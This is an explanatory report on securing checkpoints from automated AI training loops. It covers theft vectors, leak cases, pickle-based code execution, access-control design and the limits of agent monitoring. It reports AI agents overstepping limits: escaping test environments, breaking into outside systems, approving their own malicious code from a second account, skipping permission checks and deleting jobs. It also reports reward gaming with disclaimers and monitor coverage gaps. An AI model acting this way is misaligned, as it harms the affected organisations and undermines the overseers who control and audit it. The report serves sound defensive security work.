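# Access control, provenance and retention of intermediate checkpoints from automated training loops

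## What an automated training loop produces

An automated training loop trains, tests and selects successive versions of an AI model with little human action at each step. Programs or AI agents decide what to try next, start the training run, measure the result and choose which version to build on. Each version the loop saves is a file that works like a finished model, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it, retrain it or pass it on. The developer therefore has to decide who may use each file (access control), record which code, data and earlier version it came from (provenance), and decide how long to keep it (retention).

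### Weights, checkpoints and training state

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program turns the input text into numbers, combines them with the weights and calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Training changes the weights gradually to improve these predictions. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training.

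The rest of this report uses one invented example, in which a developer's loop trains a model of 100 billion parameters, saves 200 checkpoints a day and promotes two of them. A checkpoint is a candidate until somebody approves it for wider use. Promotion moves it to a stage with more users, more privileges or influence on the next round of training. At 2 bytes per weight, one candidate's weights take up 200 gigabytes (GB) and fit on a single consumer drive.

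The weights are enough to run the model. To resume training where it stopped, the loop needs the training state: the weights plus the optimizer's values, the random-number state and the position in the training data. The optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes of the weights. The most common family, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. Write g for the gradient, which measures how the error changes when that weight changes. At each step Adam computes

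m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and then, small corrections aside, moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie just below 1 and fix how long old gradients go on counting. Adam also works on a 32-bit copy of the weights, because the smallest updates would vanish in 16-bit numbers. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on protecting training runs against hardware failure, puts the total at 14 bytes per parameter.

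| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | At 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 200 GB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 400 GB |
| Adam's average of gradients (m) | 4 | 400 GB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients (v) | 4 | 400 GB |
| Total | 14 | 1.4 TB |

Some software stores less. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a measured checkpoint size of 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters, or almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. The software leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them from the 32-bit copy on loading. The same approach would shrink the training state in the invented example to 1.2 TB. Step counters and other bookkeeping added less than 0.05 GiB to the Olmo checkpoint.

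Adam's averages are harder to do without. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), omitting them from a checkpoint can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats them as essential to a successful restart. In the invented example, a developer who wants to be able to resume the run therefore stores 1.2 to 1.4 TB, depending on the software, while a thief who only wants to use the model needs the 200 GB of working weights.

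### One turn of the loop

The simplest well-documented loop is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that edits a training script, runs it for a fixed time, such as five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), reads a score, and either commits the edit or rolls it back. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) adds that the loop runs unattended overnight. The agent may modify only one file, and *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces edits as small as raising Adam's β₂ from 0.95 to 0.97. Each run trains a small model, but its weights are a by-product, because the loop carries the script forward from one run to the next.

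*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrote its own program over 80 iterations while its underlying language models stayed frozen. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%. The relevant part of the design is its archive, which kept every variant that still ran and could still edit code, and discarded the rest. The system chose parents for new variants from the whole archive rather than always building on the latest version, and it favored high scorers that had few children so far. Zhang and colleagues left training new models to future work.

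*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair faults such as deception and sycophancy in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and the single goal of raising the test scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, an untuned model with 4 billion parameters. After 104 hours and about $11,800, the agents' best checkpoint matched the score of the version that Qwen's developer had tuned for users. The agents started from the base model's weights and public data, so a newcomer who has a model's weights can train it further without the original optimizer values.

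Each turn begins when the agent reads earlier results and proposes a change, which may be new data, another training method, different settings or another starting checkpoint. In the system of Chen and colleagues, the agent then writes a short paper on the method, a second model reads the code and approves or rejects it, and the evaluator scores only approved code. Earlier versions of Athanor also required approval for each experiment, but Zhou and colleagues dropped the rule because in their experience it constrained strong agents more than it helped them. Other proposals to control individual steps of a loop will face the same objection.

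Next a job loads the parent checkpoint, trains it and saves the result. Chen and colleagues allowed about thirty minutes on one GPU; a typical reinforcement-learning job in Athanor took 1.6 hours. A separate program then loads the saved weights and tests them. The evaluator of Chen and colleagues computes, for each benchmark, the share of the possible improvement that the candidate achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

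It combines the shares by a geometric mean, so a candidate that fails to improve on even one benchmark gets zero overall.

The loop keeps or discards each candidate based on its score, which is noisy. When the Athanor agents retested 23 of their best checkpoints, 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average afterwards. The mean difference was only 0.4 points, but that is enough to swap two candidates near the top of a ranking, so a discarded candidate can be as capable as the one that was kept.

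A loop can start several new runs from one checkpoint or combine several checkpoints into a new one. The agents in Athanor repeatedly averaged the weights of two or three models, which produced a new full-size model each time without further training. The checkpoint the team finally submitted descended from 22 other evaluated checkpoints.

The public has only partial information about how much of this happens inside the large developers. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) states that frontier models now contribute to the development of their successors. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (from the news site Transformer, July 2026) reports two figures from the companies themselves: Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold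 in six months. Both figures are about coding, and a company can automate its coding without letting agents choose which model to train next.

Chen and colleagues come closest to showing an automated training loop applied to a frontier model. In their final experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training datasets on the checkpoint in around 60 hours. With the best dataset, the checkpoint scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

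None of these works gives the number of checkpoints that a large developer holds. The best available number is Athanor's 174 fully tested checkpoints, about 40 a day from four agents. The invented loop makes five times as many checkpoints of a model 25 times as large, but it is not an estimate of any company's practice.

### Where copies multiply

A candidate is usually copied to several places. The training job writes it to storage, an evaluation server fetches it and keeps a cached copy on disk in case of a second test, and the nightly backup copies whatever files are present. If each of the 200 daily candidates in the invented example is kept in training storage, on two evaluation servers and in one backup, the loop makes 800 full copies a day, including 792 of candidates it never promotes.

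Other copies look different from the original and still carry most of what it learned. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, list four such derivatives:

- adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves when a program loads them on top of it
- merged checkpoints, such as Athanor's averages
- distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs
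- quantized variants, which store each weight in fewer bits

An adapter does nothing without its base model, and it is so small that a search for large files will miss it. Quantization makes theft easier because it makes the files smaller. At 4 bits per weight, the hypothetical model shrinks from 200 GB to 50 GB, with some loss of quality.

Agents add to the spread by borrowing from one another. In Athanor, the agents had permission to read each other's work from the start, but none fetched a teammate's checkpoint for more than fifteen hours. Then the operator told them that the final result would count the team's best submission. The first fetch came 56 seconds later, and 56 more followed. Of the 32 checkpoints that the agents tested after hour 84, 28 included training by all four agents.

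A checkpoint may still exist after an agent deletes it or the researchers lose access to it. Deleting checkpoints to free disk space was among the Athanor agents' most frequent commands, but the system's services separately wrote every checkpoint that an agent had registered to durable storage. The cloud platform also took back three of the four machines in the middle of the run. The researchers lost the files on those machines' local disks, but that doesn't show that the disks were erased.

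### Why an unreleased candidate can be more dangerous than the released model

A released model has usually had refusal training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests, and it often sits behind filters, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. A reduced-refusal model lacks that training or those filters. Developers make such versions on purpose, because refusals hide what a model could do. Transformer reports that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants. In July 2026, OpenAI models without guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into a database of the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

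A loop also produces reduced-refusal models that no one asked for, because much of the safety training comes late and checkpoints from earlier stages have not had it. The early Opus 4.8 checkpoint that Chen and colleagues used had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Filters run on the developer's servers and are not in the weights file, so anyone who copies the weights, even those of a released model, gets the model without the filters.

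The tests inside a loop are also far less thorough than those before a release, since they have to run many times a day. Chen and colleagues used 700 questions on knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following to check that their candidates had kept their general ability. At that sample size, a candidate fails only if it drops by roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten methods they report, by as much as 12 points, and all ten passed; they describe the check as one that rules out a collapse. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that repaired one failure but significantly worsened another. When a loop rejects a model for this reason, a working copy with a known defect remains until somebody deletes it.

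Reviewers cannot infer how trained weights will behave from inspection alone, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, although they can infer what a script does from its text. Longer testing helps, within limits. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment of that severity. A candidate that finished training an hour ago has not yet been through any such audit.

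Not every candidate is hazardous. Most differ from their parent by a few hours of training, many are worse, and the best candidates in Chen and colleagues' work behaved more safely than the models they started from. The hazard depends most on the parent's capability. An experimental 4-billion-parameter model that doesn't refuse requests adds little to what anyone can already download, while a frontier model modified to refuse less may exist only in the developer's storage.

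### Five operations and three kinds of principal

Every rule about a checkpoint permits or forbids somebody to do something with it, and five operations cover nearly all cases.

| Operation | What happens | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Load | A machine reads the weights into memory, in order to run, test, retrain or merge them | An evaluation server loads each of the 200 candidates |
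| Run | A person or program sends inputs and receives outputs | A researcher questions a candidate through an internal chat page |
| Export | The weights leave the protected system | An engineer copies 200 GB to a machine outside the cluster |
| Promote | The checkpoint gains users, privileges or influence on the next round of training | Two candidates a day move on |
| Delete | The developer makes every copy unreadable | The other 198 go, sooner or later |

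Someone who can load a model has its weights, and can remove its refusals and save the result as a new checkpoint. This is more access than being able to run the model through an interface on another machine, which provides only its answers.

Promotion, too, covers more than release decisions. When an Athanor agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint and built on it without human approval, that checkpoint influenced the next round of training. This counted as a promotion under the definition used here.

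A principal is any identity that can request one of these operations, whether a person, a training job or an AI agent. Zhou and colleagues made similar distinctions in Athanor. The agents made the research decisions but could not change the evaluator or see the final test. The environment, a set of services outside the agents' sandboxes, ran the jobs and kept the records. The operator, "a person or an agent acting for one", saw everything and had the widest authority.

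Jobs need their own identity because they outlast the agents that start them. In Athanor, a job belonged to the environment and kept running after the agent's session ended. A job may also have wider access than the agent that started it. Suppose an agent in the invented loop cannot read a certain checkpoint but may submit training jobs, which can read everything in storage. The agent can then have a job merge the forbidden checkpoint into one of the agent's own, which gives it most of the forbidden contents under a new name.

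## How checkpoints are stolen, misused or altered

A developer has to guard against four harms, one of which is theft. They need different defenses because they involve misusing different operations, and different people, jobs and agents can cause them. Theft can happen without any file leaving the cluster. For example, if an agent has a job merge a forbidden checkpoint into the agent's own, the result is a stolen copy.

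| Harm | Operations abused | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Load, export | An outside intruder, an insider, a customer or supplier with a legitimate copy, an agent that can start jobs |
| Running a model without clearance | Run | An employee or contractor, anyone with a stolen access key, an agent that finds one |
| Altering a checkpoint or the run that makes it | Load, promote | Anyone who can change the training code, the data or the stored files, including the loop's own agents |
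| Destroying evidence | Delete | Anyone with deletion rights, including agents and scripts that free disk space |

One intruder may do several of these things, for example copy a checkpoint and then delete the log that recorded the copying. None of the four requires bad intent. An engineer who accidentally leaves a backup on an open server, or an agent that clears the wrong directory, can do the same damage as an attacker.

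### RAND's list of ways to reach the weights

A 2024 study by the American research organization RAND is a useful starting point for understanding checkpoint theft. RAND interviewed 32 people: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and the literature, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public.

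| RAND's category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Using a password or key that somebody left exposed |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that checks identities |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an additional, less secure copy of the data |
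| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping on a connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a building |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee or placing a candidate in a job |

RAND also sorted attackers into five categories, according to the resources behind an operation:

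1. amateur attempts
2. professional opportunistic efforts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insider threats
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions, in practice a few states

The five categories of attacker range from one person with a few days and about $1,000 to a thousand people with years and up to $1 billion. Each category has all the abilities of the weaker ones, and RAND matched each with a security level. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with only basic security. By these ratings, eight of the vectors were probably infeasible for the three weakest categories but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. The ratings are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much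 more about weak attackers than about states.

They also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. RAND points out that insider threats span many of the categories, not just bribery and recruitment. An employee may already have the credentials that an outsider must steal and may know where the extra copies are.

Extra copies matter more in an automated loop than they did for the companies RAND had in mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one copy in 10,000 ends up somewhere with the wrong access settings. If p is that probability and n the number of copies, the chance that at least one is exposed is

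1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the 800 copies that the hypothetical loop makes in a day, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 8%. If the developer keeps every copy for 30 days, the total reaches 24,000 and the chance rises to 91%. The formula assumes that copies are exposed independently, but copies in one storage area share its settings. Exposures would therefore be less frequent than the formula predicts, though a single one could affect hundreds of checkpoints.

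Two of RAND's assumptions also fit a loop badly. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to notice, but a loop moves full-size checkpoints between machines all day. RAND also argued that developers can put a copy-resistant interface in front of the weights, because most uses of a model don't need free read access to them. That works for answering users' questions, but training, merging and quantizing require direct access to the weights. The study covered only theft, so it left out tampering, such as the poisoning of training data.

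### Copies that got out

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum as a file-sharing download. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but did not name the person who posted the files. The largest model took up 130 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Meta had already sent copies to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into Meta to get the weights.

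In the other case, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face in January 2024, and people who tried it noticed that it closely resembled the French developer Mistral's own models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as a quantized and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked file was a derivative, which a developer can easily overlook when counting copies of its models. A watermark may help trace a leak, but it does not stop people from running the model.

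In a third case, an insider took confidential files but no weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded the files to his personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023 while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. A limit on large transfers would not have caught Ding, because documents are far smaller than weights. Nor would it catch someone taking the settings and training scripts of an automated loop, which take up kilobytes. RAND had noted that an engineer can also leave a company with a model's architecture memorized.

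In all three cases, the person who took the material had legitimate access to it, or their employer did. None involved an outsider stealing an unreleased checkpoint from a developer's training storage. Developers still expect outsiders to try. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarizes the weight security appendix of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designs its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, whom it says no frontier developer can currently stop. It also expects stealing weights to become relatively more attractive as developers verify their customers more strictly and make it harder to train imitations on a model's answers.

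### Running a model without clearance

Someone who only wants a model's answers doesn't need its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about the platforms where contractors rate and question its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the Risk Report, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to run models unrelated to their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

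The path had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the access only when someone else reported it, then contained it within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. The company says nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

Press reports from the same month may describe the same episode, since they concern the same model, but they differ on how the users got in. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group including an Anthropic contractor had been using Mythos Preview since its release and still had access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group had combined the contractor's credentials with details from a data breach at the AI training startup Mercor to work out where the model was. Its source supplied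 screenshots and a live demonstration. At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor, and said it saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond that vendor.

A user who can only run a model can still copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's Risk Report, as summarized by rud.is, counts this as a successful attack if the user collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the other model at high-risk tasks. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers such copying the most worrying possible use of the contractors' key, although there is no public evidence that they tried it.

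Anthropic also found a much larger gap on the same feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters for about 50,000 people, who had some 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people and they had permission to use the platforms, so no access was stolen. But Anthropic had never decided to give so many people reduced-refusal models. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the users had sent. After excluding the company's own tests and deliberate attempts to provoke the models, 62 conversations remained, and staff who read them found no clear misuse.

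Running a model without filters is a smaller change than removing its safety training. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them an internal research model, had gained access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models were running without filters and monitoring but had kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. A record of who ran which model should therefore also state which safeguards were active.

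### Altered checkpoints and training runs

Tampering can be more valuable to an attacker than theft, because later versions may inherit the change. The clearest public case of deliberate interference comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that online claims of 8,000 disrupted GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

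Anonymous posters accused the intern of changing the cluster's shared training software, killing colleagues' jobs and hiding code in checkpoint files. In its October statement, ByteDance confirmed the interference but not these details. If the accusations are true, colleagues spent weeks looking for ordinary bugs in sabotaged runs. Sabotage is hard to tell from ordinary bugs because training runs often fail or give disappointing results for innocent reasons.

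Accidents suggest how long an alteration can go unnoticed when nobody is trying to hide it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem in the training of Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it earned rewards meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behavior.

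A bug in a dataset caused a more direct error. The data contained examples of bad behavior followed by an honest report of it, and the developers wanted the model to learn only the reporting. According to the Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, the bug made the model learn the bad behavior too. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely to continue a harmful answer started for it as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behavior, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data. The final models were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

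In another case, the company had filters to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive models out of its training data, but they were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several model generations. Detection therefore took anywhere from days to several model generations, depending on whether the change caused visibly strange behavior. A saboteur would try to avoid causing such behavior. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint helps only if the developer knows when the problem began and still has a checkpoint from before then.

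In an automated loop, a tampered checkpoint can affect later models only if the loop selects it. An attacker who can alter the evaluator or its results may find this easier than changing the weights, because a false score can promote a checkpoint that the attacker never touched. An agent that has found a way to cheat on the test can also get a checkpoint promoted with a false score.

### Checkpoint files that run code

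Attackers can also use a checkpoint to run code on the machine that loads it. PyTorch, the most common software library for training models, has long used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, in its standard checkpoint files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call functions on the machine that reads the file. If an attacker adds their own instructions, the machine carries them out while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

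The code then has the permissions of whichever job loaded the file. In the invented loop, an evaluation server loads all 200 candidates each day and can write their scores. An agent that is only allowed to save checkpoints could use a poisoned file to act with the evaluation server's permissions. An outsider could do the same if an agent had downloaded the outsider's public model as a starting point. RAND's list covers this problem under two AI-specific vectors: existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and deliberate compromise of its supply chain.

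Safer formats store data without instructions. In Hugging Face's safetensors format, a short header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. The loading program checks the header and copies the numbers into memory, so the file cannot call a function. For its older format, PyTorch offers a restricted loader that accepts only certain object types, and made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. A few months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed that attackers could bypass the restriction in earlier versions, so developers who rely on it also have to keep PyTorch up to date.

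The full training state is harder to convert to a safe format than the weights alone. The optimizer's values are large arrays and convert easily, but programs often save the random-number state, the data position and other bookkeeping as Python objects. A developer may therefore use a safe format for finished models and still load pickle files every time a run resumes. Some models also come with their own code, which the loading machine runs if its settings allow it, whatever the format of the weights.

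A safe file format protects the machine that loads a checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether the weights have been altered. Someone could train a hidden behavior into the weights and save them in a valid file. To detect the substitution, the developer needs a trustworthy record of which weights the file should contain.

### Agents as insiders

The loop's agents have legitimate access, work quickly and run in large numbers, often with the rights of the employee who started them. Anthropic's Risk Report describes an incident that involved all of these factors. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of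 jobs.

The deletion also alerted Anthropic to the problem. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. The published accounts do not mention any access to weights, but the incident matters here because, without that record, the company could not tell a mistake from an attempt to destroy something.

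The filter failure on the feedback platforms left a similar gap in the evidence. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so no warning reached a reviewer. Anthropic could check for misuse afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts. Evidence can therefore be missing because someone deleted it or because a system never recorded it.

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents also reached stored credentials inside OpenAI. A stolen credential, like a job with wide access, lets an agent do what its own permissions forbid. Thezvi adds that OpenAI's failures before the break-in included an unintended corruption of its training pipeline. If so, agents have already altered a training run by accident.

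An agent can also supply its own approvals. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and reduced safeguards. rud.is reports that in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet without being asked to. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, proposed the change to an open-source project, and then approved it from a second account it controlled. A developer that requires two approvals to promote a checkpoint needs to know that the two accounts belong to different people.

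Anthropic monitors its internal agents, but coverage varies widely, according to rud.is. One monitor reads the reasoning of all common types of agents. A second, which also sees the requests, samples 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. After false alarms are filtered out, researchers read about 50 cases a week. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

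Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes copying itself out of the company, running secretly inside it and poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment in its current models as low, one step up from its February rating. None of the agent incidents described here is known to have involved stolen weights, and Anthropic wrote that in its own July cases Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape the test environment. The agents mostly did harm while pursuing a task they had been given. Permissions still have to account for such agents, because an agent that wrongly treats a checkpoint as its own will delete it as completely as a hostile agent would.

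### Why the cases give no rate

Estimating how often checkpoints are stolen or misused requires the number of incidents and the number of checkpoints, users or days of operation they came from. Neither number is public. The cases above span more than three years and differ so much that a total would mean little. Only the LLaMA and Miqu leaks gave unauthorized people a model's weights; in most of the other cases, someone misused or was careless with access they already had.

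Most of the details also come from the companies concerned, which choose what to publish beyond what the law requires, so counting incidents by company would make the one that discloses most look worse. Anthropic appears so often in this account largely because it publishes long reports about its own failures, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

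The best search on record initially missed an incident. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had entered outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That case had gone undetected for about seven months. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These figures don't establish a general incident rate, because all four incidents came from tests built by one partner with one misconfiguration, and a transcript search cannot detect a person copying a file.

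Attacks by capable groups are even less likely to appear in the public record. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of published cases of a state stealing a frontier developer's checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

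## Who may load and run a checkpoint

Most of the recorded incidents involved access that a person or agent already had. A developer can limit such access by granting it for one checkpoint, one purpose and a short time, instead of giving people and jobs permanent permission to read a whole storage area. In the invented loop, two evaluation servers each load 200 candidates a day, which makes 400 daily requests, not counting those from training jobs fetching parent checkpoints.

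Automated training loops make too many requests to load or run checkpoints for people to judge each one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its coding agents usually ask the user before running an unfamiliar command. Users seemed to miss even simple attempts to disguise a command, probably because almost every request they saw was harmless. Programs therefore have to decide nearly all checkpoint requests, using rules that people wrote in advance.

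### One request, step by step

Suppose an evaluation job needs to load the day's 137th candidate. It must first prove its identity. Anthropic's employees log in with hardware keys that respond only to the genuine login page, and only from devices the company has approved. A job cannot touch a hardware key, so the scheduler, the program that starts jobs, gives it a credential. The credential names the job, its code and the principal that started it, and expires when the job ends. The machine can also prove its identity. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard discussed below, requires AI chips to record which firmware they started with and to sign that record with a key the surrounding computer cannot read.

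A credential check fails when someone else holds the credential. Anthropic makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on the thief's machine. Neither rule stops an agent already inside the network and working in an employee's open session. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had, very rarely, used login credentials in ways its users did not intend. Each agent needs its own identity so the developer can cut it off without locking out the employee.

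Next, a policy program checks the job's role, its stated purpose and the candidate's sensitivity label. A role is a set of permissions for one kind of work, such as evaluation. The label rates how much harm could follow if the wrong principal got the checkpoint. The program can verify the purpose only if it has something to compare it with, such as a job specification that lists the code and checkpoints the job will use.

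Permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them weaken this step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes a reduction in such "standing privileges" among the changes to the company's research environment. The policy program can also stop an agent from using a job to reach a forbidden checkpoint, if it limits the job to the checkpoints in

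A = S ∩ U

where S is the set that the job's specification names and U is the set that the principal behind the job may use.

If the request passes, a separate key service releases the key that decrypts the candidate's checkpoint. Storage holds only encrypted files, so someone who copies them can't read them without the keys. Each checkpoint has its own key, so a stolen key decrypts only one checkpoint. A typical key is 32 bytes, so the keys for a day's 200 candidates take up 6.4 kilobytes, compared with 40 terabytes for their weights.

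Only the job's permission to use these keys expires, although developers call the keys themselves short-lived. A program that secretly keeps the 32-byte key can still decrypt a copy of that file years later. To prevent this, the key service can release keys only to chips that have proved their identity and have their own protected key storage, which Thiergart and colleagues also require.

The job then decrypts the weights and runs. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the machine can now copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production. A white paper by Anthropic and the security company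 Irregular covers two approaches: the AI chip provides the protection itself, or a protected area of the ordinary processor extends it to the chip.

As of March 2026, confidential computing still had gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU for part of their protection and that commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks. Confidential computing also does not restrict what approved code does, so the hardware protects that code even while it sends the weights somewhere else.

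Finally, the key service records the event, including the principal, the checkpoint, the purpose, the machine, the time and the safeguards that were active. It has to write the entry itself, on a system that neither the job nor its owner can change. The log can also link its entries so that later edits show. Let H be a function that calculates a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, and let eᵢ be entry number i. The log stores

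hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

so changing an old entry changes every later value of h. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the values, so the developer should regularly copy the latest one to a system that other people run. The links reveal nothing about events that never reached the log, for example when someone reads a decrypted copy on an evaluation server's disk without asking for a key.

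### Reading the logs

Logs help prevent misuse only if someone acts on them in time. OpenAI's monitoring system inspects its models' internal activity at every token they produce and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. This schedule can stop a long attack but not a quick theft, because one candidate's 200 GB of weights can be copied in 160 seconds over a 10 Gbps connection.

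In early 2026 Anthropic used a Claude model to look for misaligned actions by its internal coding agents. The model caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks in a pilot test. In real use, it flagged around 10,000 cases a week, so a second model removed common false alarms. A researcher then read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had tested the first model but not the second, so the share of attacks that would have reached the researcher is unknown.

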